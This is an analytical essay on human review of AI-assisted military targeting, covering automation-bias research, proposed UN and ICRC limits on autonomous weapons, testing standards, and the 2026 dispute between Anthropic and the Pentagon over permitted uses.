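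Few published experiments have tested serving soldiers on a targeting task with a machine that sometimes errs. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges in 2023 and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended partly on human oversight. But officers' opinions of a weapon may be a poor guide to how often they would approve its mistakes when tired. Soldiers might do better than students because they know what weapons and uniforms look like, or worse because armies train people to act fast and trust their equipment, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews.

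Adding a person does not always improve a decision, even when everyone is careful. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. For targeting, this is an argument for asking people to judge what software judges badly, such as whether a man with a rifle is guarding his sheep, and not to repeat measurements that software makes well, such as the length of the rifle.

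### Conditions for real review

Time is the easiest condition to check. At 20 seconds each, roughly what one officer reported for Lavender, a reviewer would finish the drone's 64 flags in 21 minutes. At five minutes each, the review would take more than five hours. No study gives a minimum that suits every target, but an army can work out what its own procedure involves. If the reviewer has to open a video, check a map and read two intelligence reports, 20 seconds is not enough.

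More time helps a reviewer only if they can use it to check independent evidence. The team in Kabul watched a car for eight hours and became more confident in the wrong conclusion. For the drone that searches for people with rifles, independent evidence might be a second camera angle or a call to nearby troops who know which farmers carry guns. A second program trained on the same pictures would add much less.

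The order in which reviewers see the picture and the system's label also matters. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants judged less accurately when they saw wrong advice before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. A targeting system could likewise show the picture first, record the reviewer's opinion and only then reveal its label. This would take longer, and reviewers would have to search each picture without a box marking where to look.

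Showing uncertainty can help if the reviewer understands what the number means. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people play soldiers using a device that identified friendly troops. The device could not recognise a friend without a working transponder, so "unknown" might mean an enemy, a civilian or a comrade. Participants who were told how reliable the device was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to guess. Similarly, a reviewer would benefit more from "about a third of people with this score were civilians" than from a score of 0.9, though that fraction would have to account for the base rate of civilians in the area.

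Explanations are riskier. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, while those who learned why it might err trusted it more, even when they shouldn't have. A training course therefore has to describe the system's limits, but also let operators practise on its failures and test whether they catch them.

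Such training needs staff, but the division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring after deployment is how an army would discover that its reviewers had stopped catching mistakes.

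As a targeting system becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become harder for a human reviewer to notice, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If a targeting system is wrong once in a hundred times, its reviewer may approve 99 correct targets before seeing a mistake, and by then no longer expect one. Adding deliberately wrong targets as tests would make mistakes common enough for reviewers to keep looking, but the army would need a reliable way to keep the test targets from reaching a weapon.

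Reviewers must also be free to refuse. One Lavender user described pressure to supply more targets, and an officer under that pressure can hardly treat rejection as a normal result. Beck's experiment suggests that even a little extra work discourages people. If rejecting a target requires a written justification while approving it takes one click, the form favours approval. An army could instead require reasons for approvals, and judge reviewers by their decisions on planted cases rather than by how many targets they approve.

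### Speed, lost links and mass attacks

Military planners have three main objections to having a person approve each target: events may move too fast, the link to the weapon may fail, and there may be too many targets. The strength of each objection depends on the target.

Missile defence leaves little time for human judgment. A ship's radar 25 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 30 kilometres away. The missile arrives 100 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres a second, or 33 seconds later at 900 metres a second. If ten of the faster missiles come together, a person approving each engagement in turn would have about three seconds for each. This review would also add little, because almost nothing civilian flies that low and fast. A commander can reasonably authorise fire when activating the system and leave a supervisor to stop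 the gun.

The objection is weaker when crewed aircraft may be nearby. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the Patriot operators had waited. A defensive system might therefore fire automatically on sea-skimming missiles but require human approval to fire on anything that could be a crewed aircraft. The enemy would then have a reason to make its missiles fly like aircraft, so this rule would protect aircrews but put the ship at some added risk.

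The need for speed is a poor reason to rush the review of buildings as targets. The US military's targeting system reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. Trained analysts are scarce, but many of the sites had been on file for years, so analysts could have reviewed them over the months before the war. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of buying software, but it is less convincing as a reason to rush target review. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics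 warn*).

A stronger objection is that the operator may lose the link to the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that militaries may want autonomous weapons for places where communications are degraded or cut off. But losing the link is a much smaller problem after a person has chosen the target than before. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find and select its own targets without a link.

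A weapon like the V2U is easier to justify against warships or air-defence radars far from civilians, where the indicators it uses are reliable and a target's status rarely changes. It is hardest to justify against infantry in a town, where the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also cuts off the supervisor who might have noticed a mistake.

In a large attack, one operator may not have time to review each target. If the operator spent 20 seconds on each of 100 drones' targets, the review would take 33 minutes, and the first targets would have moved by then. Approving targets as a group can be faster. If a camera shows 30 tanks advancing across open country, the operator can judge their status together. The operator can't do the same for 30 people in a street, because one may be a fighter and another a doctor.

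*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) objects to close control more generally, arguing that it is a form of micro-management that will limit machines as they become more capable. Western armies already give subordinates a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and let them decide how to carry out the mission. The paper proposes that people command machines in a similar way, although it finds that machines meet several of the principles behind this approach only in some contexts.

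The comparison between an autonomous weapon and a junior officer works well when the machine is choosing a route or dividing an area among several drones, but it is harder to accept when the machine is deciding who is a lawful target. A lieutenant sent to clear a village of fighters can radio back that it is full of families, and a court can try him if he shoots them anyway. If a drone makes the same attack, the only people to question are those who wrote its target profile and those who sent it, none of whom saw the families.

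## Proposed limits on what machines may decide

Forbidding autonomous weapons to select people as targets would prevent them from misclassifying people. The ICRC proposed this ban in its August 2026 working paper for the UN expert group, along with a rule that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking a narrow class of objects. Campaigners also want the ban on targeting people. The United States, Russia and Turkey say that existing law is enough. Under their position, a machine could act on any status that a soldier may lawfully act on, as long as its user obeys the law.

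### Bans on targeting people

The ICRC would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The ban would cover drones that search for uniforms, drones that search for rifles and drones that fire only at people aiming at friendly troops, however accurate they were. A weapon that searches for tanks would stay legal even though it kills their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

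The ICRC's main reason is legal risk. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant danger to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. These are predictions, so evidence could weaken them. A state might show, for example, that civilians left a trench line months ago, but this would answer only part of the objection, because soldiers there could still surrender or be wounded.

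The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has joined the ICRC's appeal for a treaty. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that both want to ban autonomous weapons that deliberately target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition whose members include Human Rights Watch and the British organisation Article 36, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or do not allow meaningful human control, and regulates all other autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a speech to the expert group, Bonnie Docherty praised the UN draft for also combining prohibitions with regulations.

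The ICRC and the campaign differ more over objects. Suppose an army wants an autonomous weapon to attack any lorry on an enemy supply road, and the enemy is using ordinary civilian lorries. The ICRC's second rule would forbid this, because the lorries are not military by nature. Under the campaign's two prohibitions, the answer would depend on whether the commander could still control what the weapon hit, and that might depend on how much civilian traffic used the road.

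### The view that existing law is enough

At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. It accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

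The United States also opposes new binding rules because it thinks existing laws suffice, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. The Pentagon writes the country's own limits, such as the senior review in Directive 3000.09, and can waive them.

On the last day of the expert group's work, Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, said that references to human judgement in the group's text set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that the text should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that each "must" in it binds a state only as far as its existing obligations do.

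The argument has some force. The rules on distinction, doubt and precautions already forbid a commander from releasing a weapon that will attack farmers, and a treaty that repeated them would add little. The ICRC itself worries about a text that merely restates the law. But Turkey's statement shows a weakness in the argument. Turkey reminded the group that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, and said that accepting the text did not mean accepting its contents as customary law. The United States has not joined the Protocol either. "Existing law" therefore differs between states, including on points that matter for a target profile, such as how to treat a person whose status is in doubt.

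The table compares what each position would let an autonomous weapon attack.

| Position | People | Objects military by nature | Other military objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Never | Yes, within limits on use | Never |
| Stop Killer Robots | Never | With meaningful human control | With meaningful human control |
| United States | If lawful, usually after senior review | If lawful | If lawful |
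| Russia and Turkey | If lawful | If lawful | If lawful |

### Military by nature and military by use

An object is military by nature when its makers built it for war, like a tank or an air-defence radar, and military by use when its current use makes it a target, like a hotel full of troops. A bus that has carried soldiers may return to civilian service before the strike. Tanks have no civilian use, so the ICRC sees a much lower risk that a weapon targeting tanks will hit something that has become a civilian object.

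The restriction would also exclude objects that count as targets because of their location or purpose. An autonomous weapon could not select a hill, a bridge, a power station that supplies a barracks, a fishing boat that reports ship movements or a pickup truck carrying ammunition. People could still attack any of these with weapons they aimed themselves, such as a missile sent to a bridge that an officer has chosen, because the UN group's characterization leaves out weapons whose specific target people have determined.

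Some objects are hard to classify as military or civilian by nature. Soldiers in Ukraine drop grenades from small commercial drones. Under a strict reading, an automatic gun could defend a base against a purpose-built attack drone but not against a commercial drone carrying a grenade. That would endanger the soldiers on the base, even though the drone has no one on board to protect. A treaty could say that fitting a weapon to a civilian object makes it military by nature, but that would also cover a pickup truck with a machine gun, which an autonomous weapon might confuse with a pickup carrying pipes. A narrower exception for uncrewed aircraft approaching a defended site would solve the drone problem without exposing civilian traffic to autonomous attack.

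The restriction might also encourage armies to move troops in civilian vehicles, which both sides in Ukraine already do. This would give those troops only limited protection, because drones with human pilots could still attack the vehicles. If more soldiers traveled in ordinary vans, those pilots would become more suspicious of every van, which could bring back some of the danger to civilians that the restriction had removed.

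### The UN text from December to September

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In its December 2025 draft, the group advised states to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" of autonomous weapons. Restricting the types of targets keeps unreliable indicators of status out of the target profile. A short duration leaves less time for a target's status to change, and a small area makes it easier to know how many civilians are present.

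A cap on engagements limits the damage when the other precautions fail. In the area with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the imagined drone flagged 64 people, 19 of them civilians. If its user allowed only five attacks, it would on average attack one or two civilians instead of 19, but also only three or four fighters instead of 45. The December draft gave no numbers for any of the four limits and said only that states "should" apply them.

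The same draft advised states to "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC cites that line as an earlier version of its own restriction to military objectives by nature, but Additional Protocol I uses the term "military objectives" and does not define "military objects". The phrase could be read to cover only tanks and radars, or also the hotel with troops inside. Read literally, it would also have kept autonomous weapons from attacking people, since people are not objects. The drafters had removed the restriction by July, and the ICRC asked them to restore it in clearer words.

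On 3 September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph under which states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against cutting more.

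More cuts followed before the group adopted its report, in a session that the chair dated to 4 September although it ran into the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The table compares the drafts with Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted text.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
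|---|---|---|
| Ethics | In December, "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Applicable law | In December, all international law, "in particular" the law of war | The law of war only |
| Design and development | In December, states had to take the rules into account at both stages | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent in December, required in July | References removed |

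The last row shows that the text did not weaken steadily on every point. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants complained in January that the draft lacked wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. The drafters added it by July and cut it in September, so the adopted report is about the same as the December draft on this point. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation said the problem was that such terms have separate technical meanings. It wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human's judgement.

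Removing the references to design may matter more. People label a picture "combatant" or choose a rifle as an indicator long before anyone uses the weapon. If the rules apply only to use, a state could build and stockpile a weapon with an indefensible target profile and break no rule until it used the weapon.

The accounts differ on the applicable law. When presenting the report the following week, the chair spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. That phrase could include human rights law, which also applies in war, so it is broader than the version Human Rights Watch describes. Neither version would cover a police force that bought the weapon for peacetime use.

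The drafters also reordered a key phrase, changing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in a later version. On a strict reading, the later version does not require the control to be human. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text elsewhere made clear that humans exercise the control.

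The four limits on use may have survived in some form, though the evidence is indirect. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses, and the chair said on 3 September that part of the paragraph on control still followed the group's 2023 report, which had advised states to limit target types, duration, area and scale where necessary. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a ban on targeting people or a restriction to military objectives by nature.

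### The mandate of 21 November

The adopted report created no obligations. It recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them CCW parties. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of CCW parties (70). Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for not joining a statement by 42 states, although Britain says the CCW is the right place for these talks.

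A majority cannot start negotiations under the CCW, however, because its parties decide by consensus. On 21 November they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. According to JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. By then 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

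The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument. But the states that opposed a binding text in November can oppose it again in 2028.

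Even a binding CCW protocol would apply only to the states that chose to join it. The United States and Russia could let others negotiate one and not join. They may still prefer to block it, because a treaty with many members puts pressure on states that have not joined. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get stricter rules, but without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

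### Killing people because they match a category

Campaigners argue that machines should not target people even if they make no errors. Suppose the drone that looks for rifles killed only enemy fighters who were still fighting. On this view, using it would still be wrong, because nobody would have decided that the particular person it killed should die. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots calls this digital dehumanisation.

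Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, made an influential version of the argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council and in later essays. He was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns thought a decision to kill should rest with someone who can understand what a death means and choose mercy. A machine applies its rule to a person as it would to any other object, and the person has nobody to appeal to.

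If the argument from dignity requires an individual decision about each death, it implies that much of modern war is wrong. The law of war already allows soldiers to kill people for belonging to a category. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even while asleep, whatever he is like as a person. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and few lawyers think that shelling a trench violates the dignity of the men in it.

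Its defenders can answer that the law permits a soldier to shoot but rarely requires him to. George Orwell described going out to shoot at fascists in the Spanish Civil War and seeing one run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because he no longer saw the man as a fascist but as another human being. The man was a lawful target, and a perfect classifier would have identified him as one, but Orwell's decision did not depend on evidence about the man's status.

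In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, controls his emotions and reasons morally before he fires. Drawing on psychological research, he argues that real soldiers are seldom like this, because fear, anger and exhaustion distort what they see, and armies train them to shoot quickly and to think of the enemy as less than human. He concludes that most people killed in war never receive the careful individual judgement that critics say autonomous weapons take away.

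Heller's reply is strong against the claim that human killing usually respects the victim, but less effective against the claim that the possibility of mercy is worth keeping. Orwell's decision may have been rare, but the drone operators at Bakhmut made a similar one, and an army that replaces operators with machines rules out such decisions in advance. How much they are worth is a moral question that better data on soldiers cannot settle. Anyone who values them highly must also accept some extra civilian deaths if soldiers make more mistakes than the machine.

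The dignity argument also fits awkwardly with the ICRC's line between people and objects. If a machine matches a tank to a target profile and kills the four soldiers inside, nobody has considered them individually either. Defenders can say that the weapon treats only the tank as data, but that distinction would mean little to the crew. The ICRC's legal argument explains the line better, since tanks are easier to identify than fighters and much less likely than people to be civilian.

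### Weapons more accurate than soldiers

A ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. If such a weapon existed, some civilians would die because of the ban. Russia's claim about reduced harm and much of the academic case against a ban rely on this possibility. Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of people and machines on the same identification tasks, so neither side can yet show whether people or machines would make fewer mistakes.

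The number of civilians killed also depends on how many the machine encounters. Suppose a machine is half as likely as a soldier to wrongly attack each civilian it encounters, but because it is cheap and can operate without rest, its army uses it so widely that it encounters five times as many. It would then kill two and a half times as many civilians. A supporter can reply that an army could limit how widely it uses the weapon, but then the benefit would come from that limit as well as from the accuracy.

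A ban would still let an army use accurate software for other jobs, such as blocking shots. A soldier's weapon could be set to fire only if the software also classified the target as a fighter. If a soldier would wrongly shoot 5 per cent of civilians and the software would wrongly classify 2 per cent as fighters, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.1 per cent of civilians would be shot. Real mistakes would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. Soldiers might also refuse a rifle that could fail to fire when someone was shooting at them, though that objection is much weaker for a drone strike planned over several hours.

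Supporters of a ban also point out that a treaty has to work for every army that gets the weapon, including careless ones that would use it with a low threshold in a crowded city. But careless armies may ignore a ban that careful ones obey. Experience with mines supports both sides. The 1997 treaty led most countries to give up anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. States that feel threatened may be just as unwilling to give up a weapon that finds infantry.

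As a compromise, Heyns's 2013 report called for national moratoria on developing and using such weapons until states had agreed on a framework for them. A treaty could do something similar by banning autonomous weapons that target people and setting a date to reconsider the ban in light of published tests. That would address the argument from accuracy but not the argument from dignity, which applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

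### Legal reviews and a test for status recognition

Without new rules, the main legal check on a weapon before it reaches a battlefield is the review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Some states that are not party to the Protocol, including the United States, conduct reviews under their own policies. But only a minority of states are known to have a formal review procedure, they seldom publish the results, and no outside body checks the reviews.

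Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple because it fires where the soldier points it. With an autonomous weapon, the reviewers also have to examine the target profile, since the profile largely determines who dies. They might approve the rifle-detecting drone for use on an empty island but forbid it in any inhabited place. Such conditions are useful only if the commander is told about them and they are included in the weapon's settings.

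The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS advised states to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies its targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, called for the whole section on reviews and testing to become binding. Frequent updates would make binding requirements hard to comply with. If an enemy paints stripes on its lorries, engineers may want to retrain a drone within days, while a full review could take months. Reviewers would need a fixed set of tests to rerun after each update, plus secret cases kept out of training.

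There is no agreed standard for what those tests should contain. UNIDIR's *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) describes realistic situations in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about compliance with the law. Test designers could use situations like these, but they would also have to decide what counts as passing.

Testers would first need a correct answer for each test case, based on the person's legal status rather than appearance. The easiest way to know everyone's status is to have actors play assigned parts, including medics, police officers, children, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender. However, the actors' behavior may be easier to interpret than that of frightened people.

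The standard would then have to set a maximum error rate for each of these groups, measured at the threshold and in the conditions the army intends to use. It should count errors per person over a whole mission instead of per image. It should also require tests against opponents who try to fool the weapon, and set a minimum detection rate, because a weapon that never fires would otherwise pass.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon wrongly selects fewer than one civilian in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. One mistake raises the number to about 4,700. Meeting this standard for four groups of people in daylight, darkness and dust would take at least 36,000 trials, and frames from the same video would not count as separate trials. Simulation could supply many of them, but only if its errors resembled those of a real camera. During the September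 talks, a delegation asked the drafters to put back the word "realistic" before "simulations", according to a United Nations transcript.

In an area with 950 civilians, a weapon that passed the test would still wrongly select up to one of them, on average. Someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and lawyers who think a commander may never launch a weapon expected to select civilians would say it was not. A weapon that targets only warships would pass the same test far more easily, because warships come in fewer types and rarely resemble anything civilian.

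### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military was using on classified networks, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its products could support.

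On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

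Both sides said they did not want Claude to run such weapons at the time, so they were mainly arguing about who should decide. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. Yet neither Congress nor any treaty had set the limit Anthropic wanted, and the Pentagon can change its own directive. A contract is also a weak substitute for law, because it covers one company's products and the customer can buy from another. Amodei objected to the models because they were unreliable, so his objection could lapse as they improve, whereas the ICRC's proposed ban would still apply.
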